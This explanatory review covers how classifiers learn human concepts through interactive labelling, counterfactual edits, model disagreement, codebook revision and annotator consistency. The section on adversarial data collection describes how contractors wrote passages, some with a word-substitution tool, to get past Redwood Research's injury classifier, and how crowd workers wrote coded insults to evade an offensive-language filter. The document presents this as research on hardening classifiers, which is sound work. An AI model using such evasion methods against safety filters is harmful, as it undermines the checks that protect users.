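Another suggested phrase, "Breakfast was good but overpriced", shows the intended conflict more clearly. It contains "good", so the rule labels it "product", while the language model suggests "price". If the user labels it only "price", the rule is too broad, because a review can contain "good" without being about the product. If the user gives it both labels, which the tool allows, the rule still holds. "Breakfast was pretty cheap" is a weaker test, because it matches the rule only if the tool treats "pretty" or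 "cheap" as a synonym of "good" or "delicious".

Eighteen people tried the tool. Nine labelled the topics of business reviews, and nine labelled the emotions in sentences from tales. Each person used three versions of the tool for 25 minutes each, in varying order and with different sentences.

| Edits based on the learned rules | Changed words highlighted | Average number of items labelled |
|---|---|---|
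| No | No | 70.8 |
| Yes | No | 69.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 84.6 |

The extra speed came from the highlighting. People took about the same time to label the first edited sentence in a batch with every version, but they labeled the rest much faster with highlighting. Rule-based edits alone made no difference to speed. Participants also felt they had learned more about the data with the full version, though their ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly.

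The researchers trained each participant's classifier with and without the labelled edits and tested it on the participant's own final labels. With the edits, average F1 rose from about 0.52 to 0.72, and F1 was higher for 16 of the 18 participants. The largest drop in F1, from 0.92 to 0.78, was for the participant whose classifier had been best without edits. Average precision rose from 0.63 to 0.87 and average recall from 0.47 to 0.64. The gain in precision fits the purpose of the edits, which is to expose rules that match too much.

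The classifiers trained with edited sentences also had more labelled data, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the edits themselves. A fair comparison would give the other classifiers the same number of additional labels on ordinary sentences. The study shows that labelling the edits helped, but not that it was a better use of the participants' time than labelling additional ordinary sentences.

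The individual sessions give better evidence of how edits correct a misunderstanding. One participant noticed that the tool had learned the rule (sister) for "fearful", presumably because the frightened characters in the first few examples had sisters. The participant then labelled edited sentences that kept "sister" but expressed other emotions. The rule disappeared, and the tool eventually learned (frighten)|(stand) and (small) instead. "Frighten" is clearly an improvement, but "stand" and "small" also look like coincidences in the sample. Because the rules were readable, the participant could at least see which mistake to correct next.

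The edits were designed to test the model's boundary, but they also led some people to move their own boundaries and change their labels. One added "product" to a review they had labelled only "service", reasoning that a business such as a doctor's office sells service as its product. Another decided partway through that "service" should include comments about staff.

### Examples on which two models disagree

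Most classifiers have no readable rules to guide edits to examples. In *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* (2023), Khani and Ribeiro instead find informative examples by comparing two models. Their system, CoAlign, starts with an existing classifier that a user wants to teach a new concept. In one case, a model that rates sentences as positive, negative or neutral should learn that a person's religion carries no sentiment, so that it rates "I'm Muslim" as neutral.

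The *local* model learns only from examples of this concept. The *global* model is the one people will actually use, and it learns from the original training data together with the examples for every concept. The user provides a few labelled sentences to start with, and the system then repeats four steps:

1. It gives a language model (GPT-3 in the experiments) some of the concept's examples and asks for similar ones. It favours examples on which the local and global models differ most, measured by |f_global(x) − f_local(x)|.
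2. It picks a batch of the new sentences, again favouring large differences.
3. The user discards sentences that fall outside the concept and labels the rest.
4. Both models learn from the new labels. The process stops when the system can no longer find disagreements.

When the two models label a sentence differently, at least one is wrong, so the user's label corrects at least one of them. "Alice practices Islam daily" exposed an error in the global model, which rated it negative. For "Alice is a radical Islamist", the user decided that the local model's "neutral" label was wrong. The method can also find errors that a model makes confidently, which uncertainty sampling misses, if the other model disagrees. Early on, the system also picks some sentences on which the models agree, because both may be wrong.

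Teaching a model one concept can make it worse at another. After many neutral sentences about religion, the model may learn that any sentence with a religious word is neutral, and then wrongly label "I love Islam" as neutral. Khani and Ribeiro call this *interference*. To show how it arises, they use a model that multiplies three features by three weights and adds the results. When several sets of weights fit the data, the model uses the one with the smallest sum of squares.

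Suppose the new concept covers all cases whose first two features are equal. Its one example is (1, 1, 0), with the correct output 2. The original data also contain one example, (0, 1, 1), with output 2.

| Model | Weights | Output for (1, 1, 0) | Output for (0, 1, 1) | Output for (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, trained on the concept's example | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Global, trained on both examples | (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
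| Global, after the user answers 0 for (0, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The global model fits both examples but still disagrees with the local model on (0, 0, 1), which belongs to the concept because its first two features are both 0. Neither dataset determines the label for that case, so the system shows it to the user to label. If the user labels it 0, the two models agree on every case in the concept, and the original example is still classified correctly. The local model's wrong output for (0, 1, 1) doesn't matter because that case lies outside the concept.

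Since the system keeps a local model for each concept, it can check the old concepts whenever someone adds a new one. If the outputs of the updated global model and an older local model differ, the system sends those cases to a person to label. Programmers do something similar when they rerun old tests after changing their code.

The researchers tested this on a model that judges whether two questions are duplicates. The model first learned that becoming "a positive person" means the same as becoming one "who is not negative", and then that adding a word such as "accredited" can change a question's meaning. The researchers examined 50 cases of the first concept where learning the second had changed the model's answer. With data from AdaTest, an earlier tool that also used GPT-3, learning the second concept made 24 correct answers wrong and corrected 2 wrong ones. With data from CoAlign, it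 made 7 correct answers wrong and corrected 5. For a more similar pair of concepts, learning the new one made 9 correct answers wrong and corrected 20 with CoAlign, compared with 18 and 18 with AdaTest.

Another experiment tested generation when the available examples were misleading. The concept was product reviews that mention "battery life" or "my skin", but every battery review in the starting data was positive and every skin review negative. A model could fit these data by checking only which product a review was about. CoAlign started with ten of these reviews and added 50 new ones, labelled by a more accurate model that stood in for the user. Accuracy on the full range of battery and skin reviews reached 94.5%. With the same number of reviews drawn at random from the misleading data, it was 80.7%, slightly below the 82.6% the model scored before any teaching. The random sample could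 not correct the model because it contained no positive skin reviews or negative battery reviews. The experiment therefore shows that generation can supply examples a pool lacks, but it doesn't show how much the focus on disagreement contributed.

In a version of CoAlign that selected examples from an existing pool, choosing them by disagreement worked only slightly better than choosing them by uncertainty. When the model learned two concepts about logical inference, average accuracy was 91.9% for disagreement, 91.6% for uncertainty sampling and 89.6% for random selection. When it learned four categories of product reviews, the figures were 88.2%, 87.9% and 87.6%. Much of CoAlign's value therefore probably comes from writing new examples.

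Khani and Ribeiro also ran a small pilot in which four people, three of them with no background in AI, each taught a model a concept over five to seven rounds. The first disagreements were clear mistakes by one model or the other. Later ones moved closer to the boundary, until the users could no longer say what the right label was. It is sensible to stop the loop there, since further labels would be little better than guesses.

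### People who try to make the model fail

In *adversarial data collection*, people write examples that they expect the model to get wrong, and the successful ones become training data. In an early case, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), crowd workers wrote three rounds of 1,000 messages to get past a classifier for offensive language, which was retrained on all earlier rounds before each new one. These messages contained fewer words from a list of offensive terms than messages written without a model to beat, and recognizing them as offensive took more understanding of language. The task led people to write coded insults that a pool of existing examples might lack.

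Retraining the model between rounds seems to matter. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compared 20 rounds of 550 examples written with no model, a fixed model, or a model updated between rounds. Workers fooled the fixed model at about the same rate throughout, but they fooled the updated model less often over time. People can reuse the same trick on a fixed model, so additional examples may keep covering the same weakness.

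The most ambitious early attempt of this kind came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a classifier that would almost never miss its target, using injuries in fiction as a practice problem. The classifier takes three sentences of a story and a possible next sentence, and rejects the next sentence if it introduces an injury. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* presented the project to a wider audience as a test of whether an AI can learn the boundaries of a category from examples.

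Under the annotators' written definition, the new sentence had to introduce an injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed, and the injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted. Redwood trained a classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, then attacked it in three ways, adding the results to the training data each time. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier rated as less than 5% likely to contain one. A language model paraphrased the successful passages. Finally, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and offered replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the classifier's score.

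Training on these attacks made the classifier harder to fool. Without the tool, contractors needed 20 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, the times were 13 and 26 minutes. One researcher rated ten failures from each classifier, without knowing which classifier they came from, and judged the final classifier's failures somewhat less blatant. In the original classifier's worst failure, a character who claims to be fine turns out to have only one hand left. In the final classifier's worst, a character who has just died sees her father in the afterlife, which implies that he has died too.

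The attacks made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. Among 100,033 passages, 2,447 of which contained injuries, each version of the classifier missed two or three injuries. The original version left almost no room for improvement, partly because Redwood had set a strict threshold that rejected any passage the classifier gave more than a roughly 0.2% chance of containing an injury. As a result, the final classifier also rejected 24.5% of harmless passages. Its recall was about 99.9%, but its precision was only about 9%, so its boundary was far from the annotators'. This safety margin was deliberate, and the false alarms did little harm because raters judged the story continuations that passed the filter to be about as good as unfiltered ones. The same error rate would matter more in content moderation, where it would mean removing about a quarter of all harmless posts.

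The attacks also produced more passages that people find unclear. Two annotators disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary passages but on 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Ziegler and colleagues note that the contractors tended to write borderline passages, especially against the stronger classifiers, while researchers using the same tool found more blatant failures. The contractors were told to lower the score while keeping the passage violent, which is often easiest to do by making the injury barely count. A task owner who cares most about obvious failures should ask for those specifically.

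### Artificial examples and natural data

A model trained on created examples could learn a boundary that works only on created examples. An edited sentence may be slightly odd, and a model can learn to recognize the oddness. Borderline examples may also make up much of the training data but few of the model's inputs in use. Labels can also depend on how people encountered the sentence, which a classifier given only the sentence can't take into account. One of Mocha's users labelled an edited sentence both "sad" and "fearful", and explained that it would probably have been just "sad" without the original story in mind.

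The fair test is how well the model performs on natural data, meaning examples that nobody wrote or edited to train it. Models trained on a mixture of original film reviews and the 2020 edits generalized better, including to text from other sources. People wrote those edits, so edits from a language model need separate evidence.

Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues (2024), from the group that built Mocha, ran a simulation using labels from existing datasets in *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning*. They gave classifiers between 10 and 170 labelled examples, with or without edits generated from learned rules, and tested them on held-out examples. The edits helped most when there were few labelled examples. With ten labelled business reviews, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.55 with edits and 0.38 with randomly chosen reviews alone. With 70 reviews,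 it did worse with edits, at 0.59 against 0.65, but with 120 it again did slightly better with them.

For BERT, an older and much smaller language model, the advantage of edits could become a clear disadvantage as the number of labels grew. On tweets labelled by emotion, it scored 0.36 with 30 labels plus edits and 0.26 with uncertainty sampling. With 170 labels, it scored 0.56 with edits and 0.70 with uncertainty sampling. The researchers suggest that the edits eventually repeat patterns already in the training data, and recommend returning to real data at that point. Mocha's users labelled roughly 70 to 85 items in each session, so their results are weak evidence of how edits would perform in a project with thousands of labels.

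Edits made the classifier worse when they were not filtered. The simulation normally removed edits that were incomplete, no longer matched the rule, or, according to GPT-4o, did not change the label as intended. With 120 labelled reviews, BERT's F1 on business reviews was 0.50 with all the filters and 0.21 without them, compared with 0.45 for random reviews and no edits. GPT-4o judged that 98% of the edited business reviews had gained the target label but that only 45% had lost the original one. Many were presumably like "good but overpriced", which is about both the product and the price.

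Using GPT-4o as the judge is also a problem, because some of BERT's gain may have come from learning GPT-4o's concept of "service" or "price". This would count as a success in the simulation, since the datasets use these words in their ordinary sense. But if a person's concept differed from the usual one, the model would move towards GPT-4o's boundary instead of theirs. Mocha reduces this risk by letting the user reject the suggested label, provided the user doesn't just accept every suggestion.

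The clearest warning about adversarial examples comes from a randomized study of question answering. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) assigned crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either with no model involved or with a bonus for each question a model got wrong. They then trained three models on equal numbers of questions and tested them on a version of Natural Questions, a dataset of queries people had typed into a search engine. They scored each model by the percentage of its answers that matched exactly.

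| Model trained | Questions that fooled BERT | Random sample of questions written to fool BERT | Questions written with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.5 | 46.4 | 48.6 |
| RoBERTa | 41.4 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| ELECTRA | 41.0 | 52.6 | 55.7 |

Most of the damage came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. A random sample of all the questions people wrote to fool it, including those it answered correctly, worked almost as well for training as ordinary questions. The failed attempts seem worth keeping because they show the model which of its answers were already right.

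Mixing in ordinary data also helped, but only partly. When the researchers added 23,100 original questions to each training set, every combination scored between 72.1% and 73.6% on Natural Questions. On 12 datasets from other sources, models trained with adversarial questions still tended to do worse than those trained with ordinary ones, and they did better mainly on other adversarial tests. The risk of training on an unusual selection of cases also applies to teaching a model to apply a concept, although that is a different task from answering questions.

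Redwood's experience also suggests that the proportion of adversarial examples matters. They made up about 11% of the final classifier's training data, and performance on ordinary passages did not suffer. No study here establishes the best share, which probably depends on the concept and the number of ordinary labels available. A task owner can hold back a random sample of natural examples, never editing or attacking them, to check whether created examples are hurting accuracy. If accuracy on that sample falls, the task owner can reduce the share of created examples.

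## Revising the written definition along with the labels

In most of the loops described so far, a new label changes only the model's weights. Large language models allow a second kind of update because they can classify examples from written instructions, called a *prompt*, without training on the task. The prompt can be the project's *codebook*, which contains the written definition and labeling rules that annotators follow. Revising the codebook then changes both the annotators' instructions and the model's answers.

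One sentence added to the written definition can replace many individual labels. If a model flags every post that contains a slur as abusive, adding "a post that quotes a slur to condemn it is not abusive" could correct all of those mistakes at once, and a colleague could read the sentence and object to it. But someone first has to notice that the definition lacks this distinction and put it into words, and the model then has to apply those words as intended.

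### Agile Deliberation

Google's Agile Modeling assumed that users already knew what they meant by their concept. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) built a successor, *Agile Deliberation*, for people who start with only a vague idea. They interviewed five professional content moderators and studied 20 definitions that moderators had written. The moderators found it fairly easy to outline a concept but spent a lot of time looking for images to test it, so Agile Deliberation does much of that searching.

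The definition is text that the user can read. It is also the prompt for a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input. The model classifies each image as fitting the definition or not.

In the first stage, *scoping*, a language model splits a compound concept into simpler ones, such as "people exercising" into "people" and "exercises". The model then proposes sub-concepts that might belong to the concept, with sample images of each, and the user includes, excludes or discards them. After this stage, one definition of "healthy food" included prepared healthy dishes and healthy drinks. It excluded processed food, raw ingredients, and scenes such as grocery shopping in which food is not the main subject.

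The second stage refines this definition in rounds:

1. A language model writes search queries for images that the definition leaves unclear, such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings". A search engine retrieves roughly 50 to 100 images for each query.
2. The system removes near-duplicates and groups the remaining images by visual similarity. It favours groups in which the user has often corrected the model or written comments, and gives some weight to images the user has not seen.
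3. It samples 25 images from one group. For each image, a model gives its own answer, then supposes that the user disagrees and writes a sentence about what in the definition could explain the disagreement. The system clusters these sentences and shows the user about five images that share one ambiguity, such as a creamy sauce on an otherwise healthy dish.
4. The user labels the images, sees the model's answers and reasons, and can comment on any disagreement, for example that a light drizzle of cream is acceptable.
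5. A language model writes five revised definitions. The system keeps the three that do best on the new images, then adopts the one with the highest F1 on all the images labelled so far. The user can still edit it.

The update rule in the last step is

dₜ₊₁ = argmax F₁(f_d′, Lₜ), over all d′ in Cₜ

where Cₜ is the set of candidate definitions in round t, f_d′ is the classifier that results from using candidate d′ as the prompt, and Lₜ is the set of all labels so far. Suppose the user has labelled 20 images, 10 of them as healthy food. One candidate excludes every dish with a creamy sauce. It finds 7 of the 10 with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.82. Another excludes only dishes covered in sauce and finds 9 of the 10 with one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.90, so the system adopts the second. Scoring candidates on old labels as well as new ones makes it less likely that a better rule about sauces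 will spoil an earlier rule about fruit juice. But the rule compares the candidates only with one another and not with the current definition, so a round can still make the classifier worse.

The system looks for images that are borderline in meaning, whereas uncertainty sampling picks images on which the model has low confidence. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues chose this approach because vision-language models can be very confident about an image that people find ambiguous, and have low confidence about one that people find easy. Searching by meaning may expose some of the confident mistakes that uncertainty sampling misses. It still depends on a language model to generate the right queries, so it can miss a kind of image that neither the model nor the user has suggested.

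### Results of the user sessions

To test the system, nine people without professional moderation experience each completed two sessions of about 90 minutes, one with Agile Deliberation and one with "manual deliberation", in which they searched for borderline images and revised the prompt themselves. Each person's two sessions covered different concepts, because people who have already worked out what they mean by a concept cannot start afresh on it. The concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covers clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment.

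Each participant worked on the definition for about 45 minutes, then labelled 200 test images. The researchers compared each participant's classifier with two automatic ones. The first used only the short initial description of the concept, and the second used a longer prompt that Modeling Collaborator had written without the participant's help. The table gives each classifier's average F1 against participants' own labels.

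| Concept | Type of session | Short description | Modeling Collaborator | Participant's final definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play | Manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food | Manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Agile Deliberation raised F1 over the short description by 11 points for "paid to play" and 10 for "healthy food". (The paper gives these gains as percentages, but they are differences in F1.) For "paid to play", precision rose from 0.35 to 0.57 and recall fell from 0.80 to 0.63. For "healthy food", precision rose from 0.33 to 0.44 and recall fell from 0.99 to 0.84. The short descriptions led the model to include far too much, and the revisions mostly narrowed the concepts.

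The comparison with manual work is much weaker. On "healthy food", the short description scored 0.82 for the manual group and 0.48 for the other group, so the manual group had much less room to improve. The two groups also seem to have meant different things by the phrase. If the short description led the model to flag about the same images for everyone, the precision and recall figures imply that the manual group considered more than twice as many images to be healthy food as the other group did.

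On the remaining concept, "paid to play", Agile Deliberation gained 11 points and manual work gained 8. Each average covers only about four or five people, so a difference of three points could easily be chance. When the researchers gave the finished definitions to two smaller models, the manual ones did better, improving F1 by 15 and 12 points, compared with 6 and 10 for those from Agile Deliberation.

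The comparison with Modeling Collaborator is more convincing because it uses the same participants and the same test labels. Definitions revised with a person's feedback beat the automatic ones by 6 and 8 points. Participants labelled the test images after spending 45 minutes on the definition, so they may have adopted its distinctions, which could explain some of the advantage. The study didn't test the parts of the system separately, so it is unclear whether the borderline images or the automatic rewriting helped more.

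All nine participants preferred the system to manual work. They rated the effort needed to get good results at 3.1 on average, compared with 4.7 for manual work. In the manual sessions, they tried about seven searches each and tended to stay with one kind of ambiguity. One participant, for example, kept looking for healthy food next to fried food.

### Turning difficult items into rules

*Co-DETECT* (2025) describes a tool that revises codebooks for classifying text. A user supplies a rough codebook and 500 to 1,000 texts, and the tool works from single uncertain items towards general rules:

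1. A language model (GPT-4.1) labels every text and states how confident it is. If its confidence is low, it writes a rule of the form "when [case], do [action]".
2. The tool groups similar cases into clusters of 10 to 20. A second model (DeepSeek-R1) writes more general rules for each cluster.
3. The second model merges overlapping rules, so that similar cases do not get conflicting instructions.

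The user decides which rules to accept, edits them if necessary, and has the first model label the texts again with the longer codebook. In a moderation project, the first step might produce separate rules for a slur quoted from a news report and a slur quoted from a song. The later steps might combine them into one rule about repeating abusive language without endorsing it. The clusters need a minimum size because small ones tended to produce overly specific rules.

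Ten people, five of them co-authors of the paper, tried the tool on their own annotation tasks. All ten were satisfied, although four worried that it had missed some edge cases. Three participants checked a random sample of 41 texts against the suggested descriptions and judged that 33 (80%) were well described. This check does not show that the recommended labels were right.

A separate test measured how closely GPT-4.1's labels matched those in existing datasets before and after one round of codebook revision. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.25 on hate speech, from 0.28 to 0.30 on negative emotions, and from 0.03 to 0.33 on positive emotions. The gain on positive emotions was so large because the first codebook left out many of them, and the model rarely predicted emotions that the codebook didn't mention. Even after revision, the F1 scores were too low for most uses.

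Like uncertainty sampling, Co-DETECT misses cases that the model confidently mislabels, so they never lead to a rule. The paper also warns that rules based on the model's own confidence may reinforce its biases and advises users to add only rules that an expert has checked.

Disagreement between several models can also reveal gaps, without relying on any model's stated confidence. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a project that sorts what maths tutors say into 30 categories. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 remarks using an early codebook. The researchers measured disagreement on each remark as the entropy of the six models' answers, divided by its maximum, log₂ 6. The result is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if all give different answers.

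The project's two experts then helped revise the codebook in three ways. They edited changes a language model had proposed, answered its questions about unclear rules, or labelled the disputed remarks and explained their labels. In the last two cases, a language model turned their input into new codebook text. The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models apply it to 4,032 remarks the experts had labelled.

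| Source of the codebook | Average time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early codebook, unrevised | none added | 53.4% |
| Language model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edit proposed changes | 53 minutes | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answer questions | 179 minutes | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts label remarks and give reasons | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
| Experts revise it themselves over six months | about 300 hours, including other annotation work | 57.8% |

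The ranges cover different ways of using the same expert input. Editing proposed text barely helped, even though it seems the most direct way to correct a definition. Without information about which side of a boundary the experts favour, a language model has to guess, and a wrong guess can look reasonable in writing. Labelling a particular remark made the experts decide which side it belonged on.

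The experts had already finished the six-month project when they took part, so they knew the categories very well. The result therefore does not show that three hours can replace six months. The experts also never changed a label once they had agreed on it, so some test labels may follow earlier rules than those in their final codebook. Although this is one project with two experts, it is good evidence that giving labels with reasons is a better use of an expert's time than editing a model's draft.

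### Whether models apply the definition they are given

Revising a definition is useful only if the model follows it. A model has already learned a typical meaning of "protest" or "hate speech" from its training data, so it could give sensible labels while ignoring the definition in the prompt. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, found that some correct answers seemed to come largely from the label's name. For example, a model gave the label "peace" to a sentence about "peaceful negotiations".

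In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing only the definition. For each of six concepts, they took four or five rival definitions from published datasets and studies. Three models labelled the same texts "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate" under each definition. The disagreement rate δ(d, d′) is the share of texts that get different labels under definitions d and d′. *Definition sensitivity* is the average of δ over all pairs of rival definitions.

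Labels can also change just because the wording does. The researchers therefore paraphrased some definitions without changing their requirements, and averaged δ over pairs of wordings of the same definition. They call this average the *paraphrase floor*. A model that applies its definitions should change many more labels when the requirements change than when only the wording does. Each cell below gives definition sensitivity first and the paraphrase floor second, as percentages of texts.

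| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

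In all 18 comparisons, switching to a rival definition changed more labels than paraphrasing the same one. The ratio was largest for protest with Gemma, where rival definitions changed seven times as many labels as paraphrases did. The gap was largest for assassination, also with Gemma, at 42 percentage points. The share of texts that counted as protests ranged from 5.5% to 72.0%, depending on the definition and the model.

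The highest figure in the table, 61.0% for fake news with Claude Sonnet 5, is misleading. The model received up to 50 texts at a time and often gave the whole batch one label. When the researchers repeated one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

The low figures for hate speech don't show that the models ignored those definitions either. The texts came from a random sample, and no model labeled more than 3.3% of them as hate speech under any definition. When almost every text is a clear "no", switching definitions is unlikely to change many labels. For protest and assassination, the researchers deliberately included disputed cases, which probably raised the figures.

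The models' reasons suggest that they were responding to specific rules. In one text, about a dozen people outside a school called for a board member to resign. All three models counted this as a protest under a definition that requires at least three participants and rejected it under one that requires at least 50, citing that minimum. The models also followed a real codebook revision, in which the Crowd Counting Consortium, a project that records protests in the United States, stopped counting labour strikes. Gemma changed 264 labels from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way.

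The study did not measure accuracy, so models that respond to a definition may still apply it incorrectly. One pair of definitions allows a partial check. The stricter definition of assassination requires that the target die, while the broader one also counts failed attempts. Every text that meets the stricter definition must therefore meet the broader one, but the models were consistent on only 90% to 96% of these texts.

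Smaller models can be much less stable, even when a fuller codebook makes them more accurate. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classify what one political actor did to another, using 15 categories. Average F1 across the categories was 0.46 with only the category names, 0.57 with short definitions, and 0.63 with added examples and rules for easily confused cases. But reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21% of the answers on a subset of 312 examples.

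A team can check its own revisions against the paraphrase floor, the share of a model's labels that change when the codebook is only reworded. If a new rule about quoted slurs changes 6% of the labels, and rewording the old codebook also changes 6%, the team can learn little from the total about whether the rule had any effect. It should then check whether the labels on posts that quote slurs changed in the intended direction.

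### Rules that fit only the cases seen

A definition chosen because it scores best on past labels tends to be less accurate than its score suggests. Suppose five candidate definitions would each classify 80% of new cases correctly, and a system scores them on 50 labelled cases. If their errors are independent, the best of the five scores will be about 87% on average, with the extra seven points due to luck. The effect is smaller when candidates differ by only a clause, because they make many of the same errors, but choosing again in every round can increase it. Agile Deliberation's update rule carries this risk. The study avoids the problem in its results by using 200 separate test images, but an ordinary user would have to set such images aside.

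Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, show how much accuracy gains can differ between the cases used to choose a revision and new cases. In one task, two models decided whether statements were hearsay under US law, and a third model rewrote their instructions after seeing the results. On the 25 cases used to choose the best version, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points for one model and 20 for the other. On 49 new cases, it fell by 2 points for the first and rose by 2 for the second. Revision usually helped, but across all 17 runs that ended with revised instructions, covering five kinds of task, the average gain was 7.9 points on the cases used for choosing and 5.2 points on new ones.

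The net changes on hearsay were small because the revised instructions introduced about as many errors as they corrected. For one model, they corrected 8 answers and made 9 right answers wrong, and for the other they corrected 7 and made 6 wrong. Revising written instructions can therefore cause negative flips, just as retraining can.

A growing list of exceptions is a likely sign of overfitting. *TextReg* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce overfitting, treats a prompt as inefficient if it is long and consists mostly of narrowly applicable rules. A rule such as "Salads with more than two spoonfuls of dressing are not healthy" may correct one label and never apply again.

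Detecting any of this still requires labels. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to improve the instructions they gave a model for a labelling task, without a labelled test set. Only 9 had raised the model's accuracy after four or more rounds of revision.

### Stating a concept and showing it

Written definitions are a fast way to get started. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), Wang, Yurechko and colleagues asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments they wanted to remove. Each person spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling examples, writing keyword rules, and writing prompts for GPT-4. The researchers tested each filter on 100 comments that its creator had labelled beforehand.

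Prompts gave the best F1, on average 0.14 higher than labelling and 0.11 higher than keyword rules. Almost all of the advantage came from recall, and accuracy did not differ significantly. The prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average and then improved little, while the other two methods started lower but kept improving. The comparison favours prompts because they went to a much more capable model than the simple classifier trained on the labels. It therefore cannot show that a written description conveys more than a set of labels when the same model uses both.

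Participants with clear, general preferences found prompts easiest, while those who could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't say what made it unwanted found labelling easiest. Some struggled to describe the difference between a real threat and a comment that merely used the word "shoot" or "kill". *Co-DETECT* relates this difficulty to Polanyi's paradox, the observation that "we can know more than we can tell".

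When descriptions failed, many participants pasted examples into their prompts. This is sensible because an example can convey a distinction the writer can't put into words. But it doesn't always work. One participant pasted in a comment as an example of what to remove, and the filter still kept it.

A language model can also write the description from the examples. *Prompt-MII* (2025) trains a model to do this in one step, and the resulting instructions were shorter than a prompt that listed the examples and worked better for classifying new cases. This lets people show what they mean and then check a written version of it, which matters because several descriptions can fit the same examples. People also seem to want control over revisions. In a laboratory study of 16 users reported in *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), participants preferred a tool that let them guide the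 revision of their prompts to one that revised them automatically.

Examples can also outlast any particular prompt. A team that switches to a new model may need to reword its codebook, but it can test the new wording on the labels it already has, as long as the concept stays the same.

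## Annotators whose definitions change as they label

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term *concept evolution* for changes in an annotator's own concept, and reported such changes even among people who know why consistent labels matter. Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages in two sessions, four weeks apart. Their average *self-agreement* (the share of repeated items a person labels the same way) was 81.7%, according to Amershi's 2016 talk *Better Machine Learning Through Data*. For six of the nine, the labels changed significantly between sessions.

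### What a changed label can mean

A rate of 81.7% means that a typical expert changed the label on about 37 of the 200 pages. The expert may have learned something and settled on a better definition. The changes could also be due to carelessness, or to some pages being borderline under the definition.

Carelessness alone could explain the 18.3% disagreement between sessions only if experts mislabeled about one page in ten each time. Suppose an expert has a fixed view of every page but gives the wrong label with probability e, independently in each session. The two labels differ when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). This equals 18.3% when e is about 10%.

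The direction of the changes is also informative. The researchers used a chi-square test of symmetry, which checks whether more labels moved one way than the other. For a yes-or-no concept, if b pages move from "yes" to "no" and c pages move from "no" to "yes", the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. If 37 changes split 19 to 18, the statistic is 0.03, as we would expect from random slips. If they split 26 to 11, it is 6.1, which suggests that the expert's definition became broader or narrower.

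A significant result rules out steady carelessness, but an expert who grows more careless can still produce one. Suppose only 20 of the 200 pages belong to the concept, and an expert whose definition never changes mislabels 5% of pages in the first session and 15% in the second. Most errors fall on the 180 pages outside the concept because there are more of them. About 26 pages move from "no" to "yes" and 11 from "yes" to "no", the same split as before.

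A third session would help to distinguish a change of mind from carelessness and ambiguity. Suppose the expert's definition never changed and the error rate is a steady 10%. When a page's first two labels differ, either is equally likely to be the mistake, so the third label will match the second only half the time. The same is true of pages on which the expert is torn. But if the expert adopted a new definition after the first session, the third label will match the second about nine times in ten. Carelessness can be distinguished from ambiguity because it should change labels on easy pages as well as hard ones, while ambiguity should change labels on the same few pages for many annotators.

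### Self-agreement on four language tasks

Crowd workers seem less consistent than Kulesza's experts. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowd workers label 50 items from each of four datasets and relabel them two weeks later.

| Task | Same annotator, two weeks apart | Two different annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
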